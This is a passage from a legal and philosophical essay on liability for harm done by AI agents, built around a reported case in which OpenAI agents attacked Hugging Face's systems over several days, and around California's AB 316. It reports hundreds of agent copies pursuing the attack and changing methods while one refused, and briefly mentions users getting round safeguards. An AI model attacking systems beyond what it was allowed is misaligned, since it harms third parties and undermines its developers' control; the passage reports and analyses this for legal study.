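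A standard of reasonable care fits the known facts of the Hugging Face case well. A court can examine how OpenAI isolated and monitored its agents without assuming that the company wanted a break-in. California's allegation that OpenAI acted knowingly is a stronger claim, closer to the recklessness that Krook would attribute to developers with a poor safety culture.

The main objection to a standard of care is that it ignores important differences in intention. A company that instructs its agents to attack a competitor has done something worse than one whose badly isolated agents cause the same damage. Some offences also require intention because the punishment is severe. If legislators replaced that requirement with a duty of care whenever AI was involved, they would risk convicting careless people of serious crimes. The duty of care works better as an addition to the rules on intention,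 for cases where nobody meant the harm.

Gervais and Nay object that Ayres and Balkin underestimate how often the law already finds intention without examining anyone's state of mind. But the disagreement is limited. As Gervais and Nay note, Ayres and Balkin recognise that the law can deal with actors who have no intentions by ascribing intentions to them, as well as by holding them to a standard of behaviour.

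### Whether an AI system could be responsible itself

The proposals so far all hold people or companies responsible. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List argues that an AI system might in principle be responsible for its own acts, provided that it could make moral judgements and act on them. His argument rests on a comparison with companies, which can be responsible for their acts and which, like some AI systems, are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect the world. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or somebody has arranged to take on the liability.

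Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) had already rejected the corporation as a model for AI responsibility. One of their reasons is that companies consist of human agents and AI systems do not. This matters because a company can understand a law or regret a harm only through its members. Their more fundamental reason is that the members are themselves morally responsible for what they bring about through the company. If that responsibility already accounts for the company's act, the company is a poor precedent for holding something responsible when no person is responsible for what it does.

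List's comparison is stronger for goals than for responsibility. The Hugging Face agents pursued something for days and changed their methods as they went, so it is useful to describe them as having goals. At least one refused to take part, apparently on moral grounds. But hundreds of copies went ahead, and it is unclear what holding them responsible would involve. OpenAI would pay any fine, and retraining them would be a repair that OpenAI should make anyway. The practical part of List's proposal, requiring somebody to take on the liability, does not depend on whether an AI system can be a moral agent.

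If the agents did have intentions of their own, those intentions would explain the attack, but the attack would not therefore express anyone else's intentions. An employee's private wish to cheat is not automatically his employer's, and a court would still have to decide whether to attribute the agents' goals to OpenAI.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, a California statute known as AB 316 has barred defendants in some civil lawsuits from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, for example, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the agents had attacked on their own initiative. It is less clear whether the statute applies to Bonta's lawsuit, because it refers to harm to the plaintiff and Bonta is suing on behalf of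 the public.

AB 316 removes a defence but does not make companies automatically liable. Hugging Face would still have to prove every element of its claim, which for negligence would include showing that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. The statute lets defendants present evidence that they did not cause the harm, that it was not foreseeable, or that somebody else was partly to blame. A developer could therefore still present evidence that a fine-tuner removed its safeguards or that a user deliberately got round them.

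The forbidden argument may be hard to distinguish from the permitted one. "The agents decided to do it themselves" is a forbidden argument about autonomy, while "no reasonable developer would have expected them to do it" is a permitted argument about foreseeability, but the same expert might give much the same evidence for both. Judges will have to make sure that the evidence is about what the developer could have known, since otherwise a company could present the autonomy defence as one about foreseeability.

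The statute also doesn't remove the need to prove intention where a claim requires it. If Hugging Face accused OpenAI of deliberately damaging its systems, OpenAI could still reply that nobody at the company meant this to happen. That reply would deny part of what Hugging Face has to prove, rather than blame the AI, and Hugging Face would need evidence about OpenAI's people or how the company worked to answer it.
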